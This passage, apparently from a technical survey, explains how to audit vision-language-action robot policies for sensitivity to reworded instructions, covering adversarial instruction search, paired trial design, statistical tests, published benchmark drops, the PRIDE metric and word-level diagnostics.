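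Srikanth and colleagues stopped after 3 to 12 iterations because of the computation rollouts require, which they list as a limitation. Three iterations of ten instructions allow fewer than four attempts per cell, so the search had little chance to improve on the first instruction it found in each style. To allow longer searches, they propose *surrogate models*, which predict a rollout's outcome using little computation.

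| | Prompting | Archive search | Trained generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Rephrase, ERT | Q-DIG | DAERT |
| Rollouts needed to generate instructions | None for Rephrase, some for each round of ERT | Some for each iteration | Many during training, none afterwards |
| Control over style | Only what the prompt asks for | One instruction kept per listed style | Indirect, through the reward |
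| Risk of drifting from the task | Lower for Rephrase, higher for ERT | Moderate, since J penalises constant failure but can reward invalid instructions | High, since training exploits any gap in the filters |

The drift entries are judgements based on how the methods work, because nobody has run all the methods on the same tasks and counted the invalid instructions.

The archive can control style only if someone writes the list of styles, an objection Beutel and colleagues raise to a similar search for chatbots. A weakness outside the list can easily go unnoticed. For example, "Spin the pink item to face right" doesn't fit Karnik and colleagues' categories well. Q-DIG's judge would still have to put it in one of the eight cells, where it would compete with instructions that cause failures for other reasons.

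For a single policy, it makes sense to start with the method that takes the least work, which is to request a few instructions in each style, discard the invalid ones and run the rest. An archive search is worth the extra work if some styles produce failures and the auditor needs better examples of them. Training a generator makes more sense for a group that tests many policies, because it can reuse the instructions. According to Failure First's summary, DAERT's instructions for π0 also worked against 3D-Diffuser in CALVIN and OpenVLA in SimplerEnv without further training. The group would still need to remove the invalid instructions before reusing the rest.

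## Running the trials and calculating the drop

Once the auditor has a list of valid instructions, they measure how much worse the policy does on them. A workable design for an audit of ten tasks uses 50 saved starting states per task. The policy attempts the canonical instruction from all 50. It attempts each of the task's 20 rewritten instructions from ten of those states, in rotation, so that the rewritten instructions together use every state equally often. This takes 500 canonical rollouts and 2,000 rewritten ones across the ten tasks. The auditor then runs fresh rollouts from new states for any instruction they want to single out as a failure.

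### Using the same starting states for both wordings

As with the controls, the auditor tests both wordings with the same starting states and random seeds, so neither is tested under easier conditions.

Pairing also saves rollouts. A state where both wordings succeed, or both fail, doesn't show which wording is better, so McNemar's test counts only the states where the outcomes differ. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), detecting a 20-point difference between two policies takes 57 matched pairs, fewer rollouts than two independent groups would need. The same calculation applies to two wordings. By the standard formula (5% significance, 80% power), 57 pairs are enough if the outcomes differ in about 30% of pairs, but the auditor needs about 96 if they differ in half.

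With a real robot, someone has to put the objects back by hand between trials. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) describes a comparison of two policies in which the evaluator used an image overlay to recreate ten starting arrangements and ran each policy twice from every arrangement, without knowing which policy was running. In an instruction audit, the person typing the instruction knows its wording, but a second person can score the recordings without seeing it.

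The order of the rollouts also matters, because lighting and hardware can change over a day. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a design in which every policy has one trial in an environment before the evaluator moves on to the next. An auditor can do the same with wordings, randomizing their order each time.

The canonical instruction needs more rollouts than any other, because chance error in its score shifts every drop for that task in the same direction. With ten rollouts, *RoboLab* (2026) puts the 95% interval at about ±30 points for a success rate near 50% and ±19 points for one near 90%. With 100 rollouts, these intervals shrink to about ±10 and ±6 points.

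### Why the instruction is the main unit

An auditor who runs ten rewritten instructions 50 times each has 500 rollouts but has sampled only ten wordings. This matters because the auditor usually wants to know how the policy would do on other wordings too. If one of the ten is "switch on the hot plate", which π0.5 almost always fails, running it 50 times instead of ten measures the success rate on that sentence more precisely, but provides no information about the next sentence a user might try.

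The *design effect* measures how much this matters:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of rollouts per instruction. The *intraclass correlation* ρ is the share of the variation in pass-or-fail results that comes from differences between instructions. It is 0 if every instruction has the same success rate, and 1 if each instruction either always succeeds or always fails. If half the instructions succeed 15% of the time and the other half 85%, ρ is about 0.5.

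Dividing the number of rollouts by the design effect gives the number of independent trials they are worth. For ten instructions with 50 rollouts each and ρ = 0.5, that is

500 / (1 + 49 × 0.5) = 500 / 25.5 ≈ 20.

More rollouts of the same ten instructions would hardly help, because they can never be equivalent to more than 10/ρ = 20 independent trials. Dividing the same 500 rollouts among fifty instructions, with ten rollouts each, gives the equivalent of about 91 independent trials.

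Srikanth and colleagues measured OpenVLA-OFT's success rate at 66.2% on ERT's instructions and 63.9% on Q-DIG's, each from 1,000 rollouts. But those rollouts covered only 20 instructions per method. If ρ, the correlation between rollouts of the same instruction, were 0.5, each set of 1,000 would give about as much information as 39 independent trials, and each success rate would have a margin of error of about ±15 points. The 2.3-point gap is therefore too small to tell which method produces harder instructions.

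Other parts of robotics have the same problem. For claims about unseen objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* counts objects rather than rollouts. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), an industrial benchmark in which a robot does many jobs without a reset, warns that treating the jobs within a run as independent would underestimate the uncertainty, and that the usual statistical corrections can be unreliable when there are few runs. By the same logic, a correction based on only three or four instructions deserves little trust.

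Watts and Cui deal with this by using the number of instructions as their sample size. They compare two ways of handling each of 186 instructions and calculate one difference in success per instruction. Extra layouts and repetitions make each difference more precise, but n stays at 186. They then use a *sign-flip test*. If the two ways were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative, so they flip the signs at random 20,000 times and count how often the average is at least as extreme as the observed one.

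This test needs one change for an audit because the drops within a task aren't independent: all 20 rewritten instructions share one canonical score. The auditor can first average the drops within each task, then flip the signs of the ten task averages. Ten tasks give only 1,024 combinations of signs, few enough to check them all.

Karnik and colleagues generated five batches of instructions, so their interval of ±3.8 points for OpenVLA should reflect some of the variation between batches. If they calculated it by resampling just five batch averages, it is probably too narrow.

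### Fresh rollouts for instructions that failed

Some of the instructions that a search picks out will have failed by chance. A wording with a true success rate of 80% fails three times in a row with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. Among 1,000 such wordings, about eight would fail all three trials. If the same search also found ten wordings that never work, nearly half of the 18 that failed every trial would be good instructions.

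New rollouts fix this problem if the auditor discards the original three results. A wording that succeeds 80% of the time has about a one in ten million chance of failing ten new rollouts in a row.

Ten failures in ten trials don't prove that a wording never works, because the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 0% to 31%. Srikanth and colleagues got this result on a real arm with an instruction for pushing a Coke can that Q-DIG had found in simulation, where it succeeded 4 times in 10. The canonical instruction succeeded 9 times in 10 on the real arm, with an interval of about 55% to nearly 100%. Since the two intervals don't overlap, the wording almost certainly lowered success, although the size of the drop is uncertain. Another of Q-DIG's instructions succeeded 5 times in 10 on the real arm. If that wording were as good as the canonical one, a gap this large would still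 occur about 14% of the time.

Selecting the best wording causes the opposite error, because some wordings score best by luck. Watts and Cui selected the best wording for each SimplerEnv task on 18 layouts, then tested it on six others. Its advantage over the canonical wording held up, so luck hadn't inflated it.

The researchers were less strict when searching for single-word edits that change π0.5's success. They tested 426 pairs of wordings at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests, and they acknowledge that about 21 pairs would appear significant by chance. On tasks from π0.5's fine-tuning data, 44% of pairs differed significantly, far more than chance can explain. On other tasks, 5% did, which is about what chance would produce.

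### Choosing a summary number

Very different problems can produce the same average drop. In this invented example, three policies each attempt two tasks from the kitchen scene, with 50 rollouts per instruction. Success rates are in per cent.

| | Policy C | Policy D | Policy E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl on stove, canonical | 96 | 96 | 40 |
| Bowl on stove, three paraphrases | 76, 74, 78 | 94, 96, 14 | 26, 24, 28 |
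| Open drawer, canonical | 90 | 90 | 40 |
| Open drawer, three paraphrases | 70, 72, 68 | 88, 90, 56 | 26, 22, 24 |
| **Mean over paraphrases** | 73 | 73 | 25 |
| **Drop, in points** | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| **Relative drop** | 22% | 22% | 38% |
| **Worst paraphrase per task, averaged** | 71 | 35 | 23 |
| **Paraphrases below half the canonical rate** | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Policies C and D have the same mean and the same drop. But policy C does somewhat worse on every paraphrase than on the original instruction, while policy D handles four of the six paraphrases almost perfectly and nearly always fails on one. Policy D would rarely work for a user who prefers that wording. The average for the worst paraphrases and the share of paraphrases below a threshold both show this difference.

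The worst-paraphrase figure tends to fall as the auditor tries more paraphrases, so it is comparable only between audits that used the same number per task. It may also be low by chance. Policy C succeeded in 35, 36 and 34 of 50 rollouts on the three drawer paraphrases, so the "worst" one may be no worse than the others, and the auditor should test that paraphrase again before reporting the figure. The share below a threshold is less sensitive to a single unlucky result, but the threshold is arbitrary, so the auditor should choose it in advance.

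Policy E has the smallest drop in points and the largest relative drop. The drop in points is how many more failures a user would see in 100 attempts. It can't exceed the canonical score, so it makes a poor policy look robust. The relative drop corrects for that, but when the canonical score is low, a few more successes or failures can change it a lot. Reporting the canonical and rewritten success rates lets readers calculate both drops. None of these summaries accounts for how often people would use each wording.

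### Why published drops range from nothing to nearly ninety points

The next table lists the main published results, with success rates in per cent and drops in percentage points. A semicolon separates two results in the same row. One row comes from *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that disturbs a policy's camera images, instructions, joint readings and movements, as well as the scene.

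| Study | Policy and scenes | Source of the new wording | Canonical | Rewritten | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan and colleagues | ACT, two-armed tasks | Fixed paraphrases | 44.5 | about 44.2 | about 0.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | RT-1 (late in training), picking up objects | Random choice from ten paraphrases | 36 | 22 | 14 |
| Fei and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT; OpenVLA, LIBERO | Fixed rewordings | 97.1; 76.5 | 81.5; 26.8 | 15.6; 49.7 |
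| Chen and colleagues | π0.5, LIBERO | Synonyms, strongest setting | 97.0 | 68.5 | 28.5 (doubtful baseline) |
| Srikanth and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Goal | Rephrase; Q-DIG | 97.4 | 90.3; 63.9 | 7.1; 33.5 |
| *IndustrialVLA-Bench* | Six policies, LIBERO | Fixed paraphrases | 96.5 to 98.1 | 51.2 to 82.2 | 15.7 to 45.4 |
| Watts and Cui | π0.5, LIBERO tasks outside; inside its fine-tuning data | Deliberately convoluted rewordings | 52; 97 | 48; 47 | 4; 50 |
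| Karnik and colleagues | OpenVLA, SimplerEnv; 3D-Diffuser, RLBench | ERT without feedback | 76.0; 79 | 30.8; 3 | 45.2; 76 |
| Tong and colleagues | π0, LIBERO | Generator trained to cause failures | 93.33 | 5.85 | 87.5 |

Comparisons within one study give the clearest explanations because most other conditions stay the same. Srikanth and colleagues tested the same OpenVLA-OFT in the same scenes with searched instructions and with ordinary rephrasings, and the searched instructions lowered its score by more than four times as many points. As with DAERT, the larger drop shows how badly wording can affect the policy, not what a typical user would see.

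The policy matters just as much. Ordinary rephrasing cost OpenVLA-OFT 7.1 points, but it cost GR00T N1.6 48.8 points on the same tasks.

In Watts and Cui's row, convoluted wording halved π0.5's success on tasks from its fine-tuning data but made no measurable difference on others. They suggest that the policy attends to language only where training taught it to. The drop can be just as small when the scene makes the task obvious. Watts and Cui cite another benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, in which neither paraphrases nor nonsensical instructions reduced accuracy.

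RT-1's 14-point drop in Wang and colleagues' test is more serious than it looks beside the others, because its canonical score was only 36%.

*On the Vulnerability of LLM/VLM-Controlled Robotics*, by Wu, Chakraborty and colleagues, reports that simple changes reduced success by 22.2% and 14.6% in two robot systems. These figures don't belong in a table of drops caused by wording alone, because the changes affect the robot's perception as well as its instructions.

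### Two language tests, two rankings

*IndustrialVLA-Bench* ran six policies on two sets of reworded LIBERO instructions, LIBERO-Para and the language part of LIBERO-Plus. The policies' averages differ by at most 1.58 points on the canonical instructions but by up to 31.08 points on LIBERO-Para. FastWAM and Cosmos Policy are *world-action models*, which use learned predictions of video or of how the scene will change.

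| Policy | LIBERO-Plus language (rank) | LIBERO-Para (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 91.09% (1) | 82.24% (1) |
| Cosmos Policy | 89.07% (2) | 70.50% (5) |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 89.02% (3) | 75.73% (2) |
| OpenPI (π0.5) | 85.97% (4) | 71.33% (4) |
| GR00T N1.7 | 83.88% (5) | 74.26% (3) |
| FastWAM | 66.99% (6) | 51.16% (6) |

The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is only 0.60, where 1 would be an exact match. With six policies, a small change in scores can shift the correlation considerably. Cosmos Policy leads Xiaomi-Robotics-0 by 0.05 points on LIBERO-Plus, and swapping those two would raise the correlation to 0.77. The difference in scores is more convincing than the difference in ranks. Cosmos Policy scores 18.57 points lower on LIBERO-Para than on LIBERO-Plus, while UnifoLM-VLA-0 scores only 8.85 points lower.

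The scenes may explain part of the gap. LIBERO-Plus covers all four LIBERO suites, and in some of them a policy can succeed without using the instruction. CoBoVLA compares LIBERO-Para scores with standard LIBERO-Goal scores, which suggests that LIBERO-Para uses the LIBERO-Goal tasks, where the policy needs the instruction. If so, LIBERO-Para should be harder than LIBERO-Plus for every policy, and hardest for those that rely most on the scene. An auditor could check this by comparing LIBERO-Para scores with scores on only the LIBERO-Goal part of LIBERO-Plus.

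Some results in the ranking are also less reliable than others. The benchmark's developers count only OpenPI, GR00T N1.7 and FastWAM as faithful to the official test procedure, and they treat Cosmos Policy's results as unverified. Even among the three faithful ones, OpenPI and GR00T N1.7 swap ranks between the two tests.

The reported spreads can also make a score look more precise than it is. OpenPI's score of 71.33% on LIBERO-Para has a standard deviation of 0.05 points across three repeats of the same 4,092 task configurations. This shows that the score is repeatable, but as the developers note, it isn't a confidence interval, and another set of paraphrases could give a quite different score.

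### Synonyms and typing errors in LIBERO-MOR

Chen and colleagues ran seven VLAs on 40 LIBERO tasks, applying one disturbance at a time at three strengths. They paired every disturbed rollout with an undisturbed one that had the same task, seed and starting state. From the weakest setting to the strongest, the probability of replacing a word with a synonym rose from 20% to 85% for paraphrases, and the probability of corrupting each character rose from 3% to 24% for typing errors. The table gives success rates in per cent for five of the policies, with 200 rollouts per policy at each setting.

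| Policy | Undisturbed | Synonyms, mildest → strongest | Typing errors, mildest → strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 71.0 → 68.5 | 71.5 → 57.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 61.0 → 56.5 | 66.5 → 58.0 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 95.0 | 61.5 → 61.0 | 61.0 → 42.5 |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 57.0 → 54.0 | 52.5 → 32.5 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 70.0 → 64.5 | 62.0 → 24.5 |

Something other than the disturbance probably differed between rollouts with and without it, because even very mild disturbances came with large drops. π0.5 scored 25.5 points lower with the mildest typing errors, but "Put the bowl on the stove" has 25 characters, so at a 3% error rate it would be unchanged almost half the time. Saving the camera images as high-quality JPEGs barely alters them, yet π0.5 scored 22.5 points lower with them and GR00T N1.7 scored 33.5 points lower.

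One possible cause is the limit of 220 steps per rollout. If this limit cut off the long tasks in LIBERO-Long during the disturbed rollouts but not the undisturbed ones, a policy could complete at most three of the four suites, or 75% of rollouts. None of π0.5's scores at the mildest settings is above 76%. But π0.5 also scored 93% with five extra objects in the scene, which this can't explain.

Comparing the mildest setting with the strongest avoids the doubtful baseline, as long as the unknown problem affects both settings equally. By this measure, more synonyms lower these policies' scores by 0.5 to 5.5 points, and more typing errors lower them by 8.5 to 37.5. But the strongest typing errors corrupt about six of the 25 characters in the bowl instruction, and a person might not be able to read the result either. The middle setting, which corrupts 10% of characters, is a fairer test. At that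 setting, TBD-VLA falls from 62% to 44% and π0.5 from 71.5% to 64.5%.

Chen and colleagues also kept the original instruction and added one irrelevant clause. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to 0.5% and AVA-VLA's to 1.5%, while π0.5 still scored 69%. Misunderstanding alone probably doesn't explain a score near zero across all four suites, since a policy that ignored the instruction would still complete some of the tasks. Chen and colleagues list instruction formatting among the things to examine, and an auditor should rule out a formatting fault before concluding that the policy misunderstood the language.

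## Finding which words cause the failure

A failing instruction, such as "Grip the handle gently and pull it towards yourself", usually differs from the canonical one in several ways. Auditors have to vary each difference separately to find out which one causes the failure.

### Rewording objects and actions separately

In *LIBERO-Para*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale. They wrote 4,092 paraphrases of the ten LIBERO-Goal instructions, varying the words for objects and the words for actions independently, and kept the scenes and success checks unchanged. The table shows their types of paraphrase for "turn on the stove".

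| What changes | How | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Added word | "Turn on the gas stove" |
| Object | Synonym (two types) | "Turn on the cooktop" |
| Action | Added adverb | "Carefully turn on the stove" |
| Action | Synonym (two types) | "Fire up the stove" |
| Action | Two joined steps | "Go to the stove and turn it on" |
| Action | Subordinate clause | "Turn on the stove so that it becomes hot" |
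| Action | Statement of need | "I need the stove turned on" |
| Action | Polite request | "Could you turn on the stove?" |
| Action | Request for permission | "May I have the stove turned on?" |
| Action | Question | "Is the stove heating up?" |
| Action | Hint | "The stove is still off" |

Three object types, ten action types and their 30 combinations make 43 types of paraphrase, most with about 100 instructions each. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the paraphrases, and human judges agreed that nearly all of a sample kept the original meaning. Kim and colleagues ran seven policies on every paraphrase with five random seeds.

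The results below are success rates in per cent, and drops are in percentage points. "Names kept" covers paraphrases that keep the object's usual name, including those that add a word to it, such as "gas stove". "Names replaced" covers paraphrases that use a synonym instead. Most paraphrases in both groups also reword the action.

| Policy | Canonical | All paraphrases | Drop | Names kept | Names replaced |
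|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8 | 76.0 | 22.8 | 89.4 | 63.8 |
| π0.5 | 97.6 | 71.4 | 26.2 | 88.5 | 56.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all four suites | 96.1 | 63.7 | 32.4 | 90.4 | 39.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on LIBERO-Goal | 97.9 | 64.7 | 33.2 | 90.0 | 41.7 |
| X-VLA | 97.8 | 62.1 | 35.7 | 80.2 | 46.1 |
| π0.5, vision-language part frozen | 78.6 | 39.1 | 39.5 | 50.0 | 30.2 |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2 | 46.3 | 51.9 | 66.2 | 29.1 |

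Success is between 19.8 and 51.0 points lower when paraphrases replace the names than when they keep them. The last two columns split the same paraphrases into two groups of similar size, so this gap is part of the overall drop, not an addition to it. For the OpenVLA-OFT trained on LIBERO-Goal, success is 7.9 points below the canonical score when the names stay and 56.2 points below when they change. The paraphrases that change the names make up 52% of the total, so they account for about 88% of the drop (0.52 × 56.2 / 33.2). For the other policies, the share ranges from 64% to 91%.

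Rewording the action also lowers success, most of all when the instruction no longer sounds like one. Averaged over the seven policies and all the object wordings, success was 82.7% with the action words unchanged and 65% to 70% with a new verb or an added adverb. It was 57% to 64% for the two-clause sentences, needs and requests, and about 48% for questions and hints. (The 82.7% is below the canonical average of 95.0% because it includes instructions with new object names.)

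Adverbs, one of the five causes of failure that Karnik and colleagues listed, did little harm by themselves. Kim and colleagues give the same success rate, 90.8%, for each of three instructions that add only "carefully", so the figure is presumably an average for that type of instruction.

Adverbs seem to do more harm when the object's name is also replaced with a synonym. Instructions with an added adverb average 70.1% success across all four object wordings. If adding a word like "gas" to the name did as little harm as adding the adverb, the instructions with both an adverb and a synonym must have averaged about 50%, compared with 70% to 72% when only the name was replaced. The two groups may contain different synonyms, so this is only weak evidence that the edits interact.

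### Why object names matter so much here

Kim and colleagues point out that LIBERO-Goal's instructions use one fixed name for each object, so a policy trained on them never learns that a "cooktop" is a stove. They also argue that a policy can recover from an unfamiliar verb more easily than from an unfamiliar noun, because the object often implies the action. For example, there is little to do with a stove except turn it on.

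The second argument depends on the task set. Six of LIBERO-Goal's ten instructions begin with "put" and differ only in what the robot moves and where it puts it, so nearly all the information is in the nouns. In CALVIN, the verb has to distinguish pushing a block from rotating it, and 3D-Diffuser did very badly on ERT's worst instructions for rotation. More generally, policies may be most likely to fail when a rewrite changes the words that distinguish the tasks in a scene. Nobody has tested this directly, but an auditor could compare the effect of the same verb synonyms in scenes where the verb distinguishes the tasks and scenes where it doesn't.

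Training on more tasks doesn't necessarily make a policy less sensitive to replaced names. The version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites had learned four times as many tasks as the other version, but replacing names hurt it slightly more.

Forgetting language during the LIBERO training can't be the only reason policies fail. Kim and colleagues froze the vision-language part of π0.5 after its general pretraining and trained only the part that produces movements. This version still lost 40% of its success when names changed, compared with 37% for the fully trained version.

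The two versions may also differ in their training data, which would confound the comparison. Kim and colleagues list all four suites as training data for both versions, but CAU HAI Lab's *Pi 0.5 — LIBERO-Goal (expert-only)*, the download page for the frozen version, lists only LIBERO-Goal.

### Comparing the paths of failed rollouts

Kim and colleagues compared the gripper's path in each failed rollout with its usual path when the same policy succeeds, to see whether the robot was attempting the right task or doing something else.

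Comparing two paths moment by moment would penalize differences in timing. If a robot pauses and then does everything correctly, its gripper is in the wrong place at most moments even though its path is right. *Dynamic time warping* (DTW) solves this by letting a point on one path match several points on the other, as long as their order stays the same. It then finds the matching with the smallest total distance.

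Suppose the gripper's height at four moments is 0, 10, 20 and 20 cm on the normal path, and 0, 0, 10 and 20 cm in a rollout that starts late. Comparing them moment by moment gives differences of 0, 10, 10 and 0 cm, or 20 cm in total. DTW matches both of the rollout's zeros to the single zero on the normal path, and the rollout's only 20 to both 20s on the normal path, so the total distance is 0.

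For each policy and task, the comparison works as follows:

1. Reduce every successful path to 50 gripper positions and average them into a reference path.
2. Cut every rollout to at most the length of the longest success, reduce it to 50 positions, and calculate its DTW distance from the reference path.
3. Set the threshold at the largest distance of any successful rollout.
4. Count a failure within the threshold as an error of execution, and one beyond it as an error of planning.

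Between 79.5% and 95.5% of failures were beyond the threshold and so counted as planning failures. The frozen π0.5 had the lowest share, and it often followed roughly the right path but carried out the movement badly. The high shares aren't due to the choice of threshold, because it was the loosest of the four that Kim and colleagues tried, and the stricter ones put even more failures in the planning group.

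These failures may not all be planning errors. A robot that freezes, or that picks up the right bowl, drops it and wanders around, would also end up beyond the threshold. LIBERO-Goal allows a better test because its ten tasks start from the same arrangement and each has its own reference path. An auditor could compare every failed rollout with all ten reference paths. If the rollout matches another task's path, the robot probably did the wrong task, but if it matches none, the wording may have just disrupted the movement.

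### When a new name disturbs the movement

Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, provides evidence of such disruption from an experiment about weight. Xu wanted to know whether policies lift an object differently if the instruction implies that it is heavy. Six VLAs attempted 13 LIBERO tasks, with 20 rollouts per task and condition. For the milk task, the conditions were:

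| Name in the instruction | Weight |
|---|---|
| "milk" (original) | 31.7 g |
| "carton of milk" | 31.7 g |
| "empty carton of milk" | 31.7 g |
| "full carton of milk" | 308.9 g |

With the full containers, SmolVLA's success rate fell from 71% to 12% and OpenVLA's from 81% to 49%. Most of this loss came from the words, because success was at most 8 points lower with the full containers than with the "empty" ones, which were no heavier than usual. SmolVLA therefore succeeded at most 20% of the time with the "empty" containers, and OpenVLA at most 57%.

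SmolVLA also lifted more slowly after every change to the object's name, even when the instruction described the carton as empty. Ten of the 13 tasks come from LIBERO-Object, where a policy can largely infer the task from the scene, so confusion about which item to fetch is less likely to explain the slower lifting than it would be in LIBERO-Goal.

π0.5 stayed within 5 points of its original score in all these conditions, although it lost 32.5 points in LIBERO-Para when synonyms replaced the object names. "Carton of milk" still contains "milk". π0.5 seems to tolerate extra words around a familiar noun much better than the loss of that noun.

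### How PRIDE measures distance

A plain success rate gives equal weight to success on "carefully turn on the stove" and "the stove is still off", although the second is presumably harder. Kim and colleagues propose a score called PRIDE that gives more credit for success on paraphrases further from the original instruction.

The first part of the distance compares the *content words*, those that name actions and objects. Let o₁ to oₙ be the content words of the original instruction, p₁ to pₘ those of the paraphrase, and e(w) the embedding of a word w. *Keyword similarity* finds the closest match for each original word and averages the results:

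S_K = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(e(oᵢ), e(pⱼ))

The second part compares grammar. A program called a parser turns each instruction into a tree that links every word to the word it depends on. The labels in the tree give parts of speech and grammatical relations, so the words themselves don't count. The tree edit distance, TED, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one tree into the other. *Structural similarity* is

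S_T = 1 − TED(T_O, T_P) / (|T_O| + |T_P|),

where T_O and T_P are the trees of the original and the paraphrase, and |T| is the number of words in a tree. The *paraphrase distance* combines the two parts:

PD = 1 − (α · S_K + (1 − α) · S_T)

By default, α is 0.5, which gives them equal weight.

Take "turn on the range" as a paraphrase of "turn on the stove". Kim and colleagues report a keyword distance (1 − S_K) of 0.34 and a structural distance (1 − S_T) of 0.38. If the content words are "turn" and "stove", then "turn" matches itself with a similarity of 1, and "stove" must match "range" with a similarity of about 0.32:

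S_K = (1 + 0.32) / 2 = 0.66

Each instruction has four words, so the reported structural distance corresponds to three edits:

S_T = 1 − 3 / (4 + 4) ≈ 0.62

PD = 1 − (0.5 × 0.66 + 0.5 × 0.62) = 0.36

The three edits look like a mistake. Replacing one noun with another doesn't change the grammar, so TED should be 0 and PD should be 0.17. The parser probably analysed one of the two sentences wrongly, perhaps by treating "on" as part of the verb in one and as a preposition in the other. Such mistakes can't be very common, because the average structural distance for instructions that change only the object's name is 0.05 to 0.07.

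### How the scores add up

Kim and colleagues define PRIDE for a single attempt as PD if the robot succeeds and 0 if it fails. The totals they report, such as 65.4 for π0.5, can't be plain averages of these scores. Judging from the figures for each type, PD averages about 0.24 over the benchmark, so a policy that always succeeded would average only about 24 out of 100.

The missing step is division by the highest possible score. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, write it out:

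PRIDE = 100 · Σ yᵢ · PDᵢ / Σ PDᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. PRIDE is therefore a success rate in which each attempt counts in proportion to its distance. For example, if a robot succeeds on a paraphrase with a distance of 0.06 and fails on one with a distance of 0.36, its ordinary success rate is 50% but its PRIDE score is 100 × 0.06 / 0.42, or about 14.

On the benchmark itself, the weighting makes much less difference. π0.5 falls from 71.4 to 65.4 and VLA-Adapter from 46.3 to 36.1. The seven policies stay in the same order, but VLA-Adapter's larger relative fall shows that its successes were concentrated on the closer paraphrases.

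### Whether distance measures difficulty

Distance predicts failure fairly well for whole types of paraphrase. When results are averaged by type, the correlation between distance and success ranges from −0.671 to −0.877 depending on the policy, so distance accounts for 45% to 77% of the variation in average success. It probably predicts less well for single instructions, because averaging hides the differences within a type.

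Equal weights for words and grammar are also hard to justify. When Kim and colleagues gave more weight to keywords, the scores of all seven policies fell. New words therefore coincide with failure more than new grammar does, which fits the results for object names.

The larger problem is that a distance formula gives an instruction the same score for every policy, while difficulty depends on what a policy has learned. Watts and Cui found that π0.5 turned on a stove in 100% of rollouts for "fire up the stove" and 6% for "turn on the stove". The latter is one of LIBERO's own instructions, so a distance formula would rate it as the easier of the two, even though the policy usually failed on it. π0.5 is reliable on the canonical LIBERO-Goal instructions, so this result probably comes from a scene outside its fine-tuning data.

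PRIDE is a reasonable summary of how far a set of paraphrases strays from the original instruction, but the success rates for each type of paraphrase are more useful for finding the causes of failure.

### Changing one word at a time

Watts and Cui looked for pairs of wordings that differ by a single edit but have very different success rates. They started with many rephrasings that the robot had already attempted, and had a language model propose promising comparisons. They then ran each wording 72 times for π0 in SimplerEnv and 50 times for π0.5 in LIBERO. The π0 model had already trained on rephrased instructions, so its weaknesses here are ones that remained after that training. The table shows some of the edits they found.

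| Edit | Policy | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| "stove" → "hot plate" (after "switch on the") | π0.5 | −98 points |
| "plate" → "dish" | π0.5 | −56 points |
| "plate" → "dish" | π0 | −19 points |
| "soda" → "pepsi" | π0 | +39 points |
| "Pepsi" → "pepsi" | π0 | +44 points |
| Adding "purple" before "eggplant" | π0 | +61 points in one task, −30 in another |
| Adding "black" before "keyboard" | π0 | +42 points |
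| Adding "black" before "bowl" | π0.5 | −20 points |

To decide whether a difference was real, Watts and Cui used a *two-proportion z test*. For two wordings with success rates p₁ and p₂, n rollouts each, and a combined success rate p,

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p) · 2/n).

A z value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. For "switch on the stove" and "switch on the hot plate", p is 0.51 and z is about 9.8. A strict correction for the 426 pairs that Watts and Cui tested would raise the required value to about 3.9, still far below the stove result. A difference of 18 points, the smallest that Watts and Cui accepted for π0.5, would fail this stricter test at most success rates.

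Watts and Cui searched for large effects and kept only those that passed the test, so the edits in the table aren't typical of ordinary rewording.

They also removed eight of the 23 significant sets for π0.5 because the losing phrase could refer to more than one object in the scene. If "bottle" fits two objects, the robot may fail because of the ambiguity rather than the word. "Hot plate" may pose a related problem because it contains "plate". If the scene also has a plate, as in LIBERO-Goal, the robot may have reached for that instead. Trying "hob" and recording where the gripper goes would test this explanation.

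Specific everyday names repeatedly worked better than category words such as "can", "dish", "drink" and "thing", even when the specific name never appeared in the training data. The effect of capitalizing "Pepsi" is harder to explain by meaning. Language models split text into tokens before processing it, and "Pepsi" and "pepsi" can produce different tokens, so Watts and Cui suggest that the policy is sensitive to tokens rather than words.

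### Searching for the best wording

Single edits can show that a word hurts performance, but an auditor may want to know whether any wording would work. If none does, the policy may lack the physical skill, and studying the language further won't help. Watts and Cui tested this with an *oracle phrase search*. In each of three rounds, a vision-language model wrote 16 rephrasings of a task, and the robot attempted them all. In later rounds, the model saw every earlier wording and its score. Watts and Cui kept the best wording and retested it with new rollouts.

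Watts and Cui compared π0's performance on five tasks whose nouns all appear in its training instructions with its performance on seven tasks that have at least one unfamiliar noun. The second group's success rate was 21 points lower with the canonical instructions, but only 3 points lower with the best wordings. The robot could often make the movement required for tasks with unfamiliar nouns, but needed a different instruction to trigger it. Watts and Cui conclude that much of what looks like poor generalization to new tasks is poor generalization to new phrases.

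The evidence is weaker for π0.5. The best wordings raised its success from 97% to 99% on LIBERO tasks from its fine-tuning data and from 52% to 66% on other tasks. This narrowed the gap between the two groups of tasks only from 45 points to 33. Either the search missed wordings that would have worked, or π0.5 can't do many of the other tasks reliably.

### Where the meaning is lost inside a policy

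Testing different words shows what triggers a failure but not what happens inside the policy. Yin and Zhang examined the internals of VLA-Adapter, which passes the output of a small vision-language model, Qwen, to a separate network that produces movements. Their baseline of 46.8% on LIBERO-Para is close to Kim and colleagues' 46.3%, so both groups were studying the same weakness.

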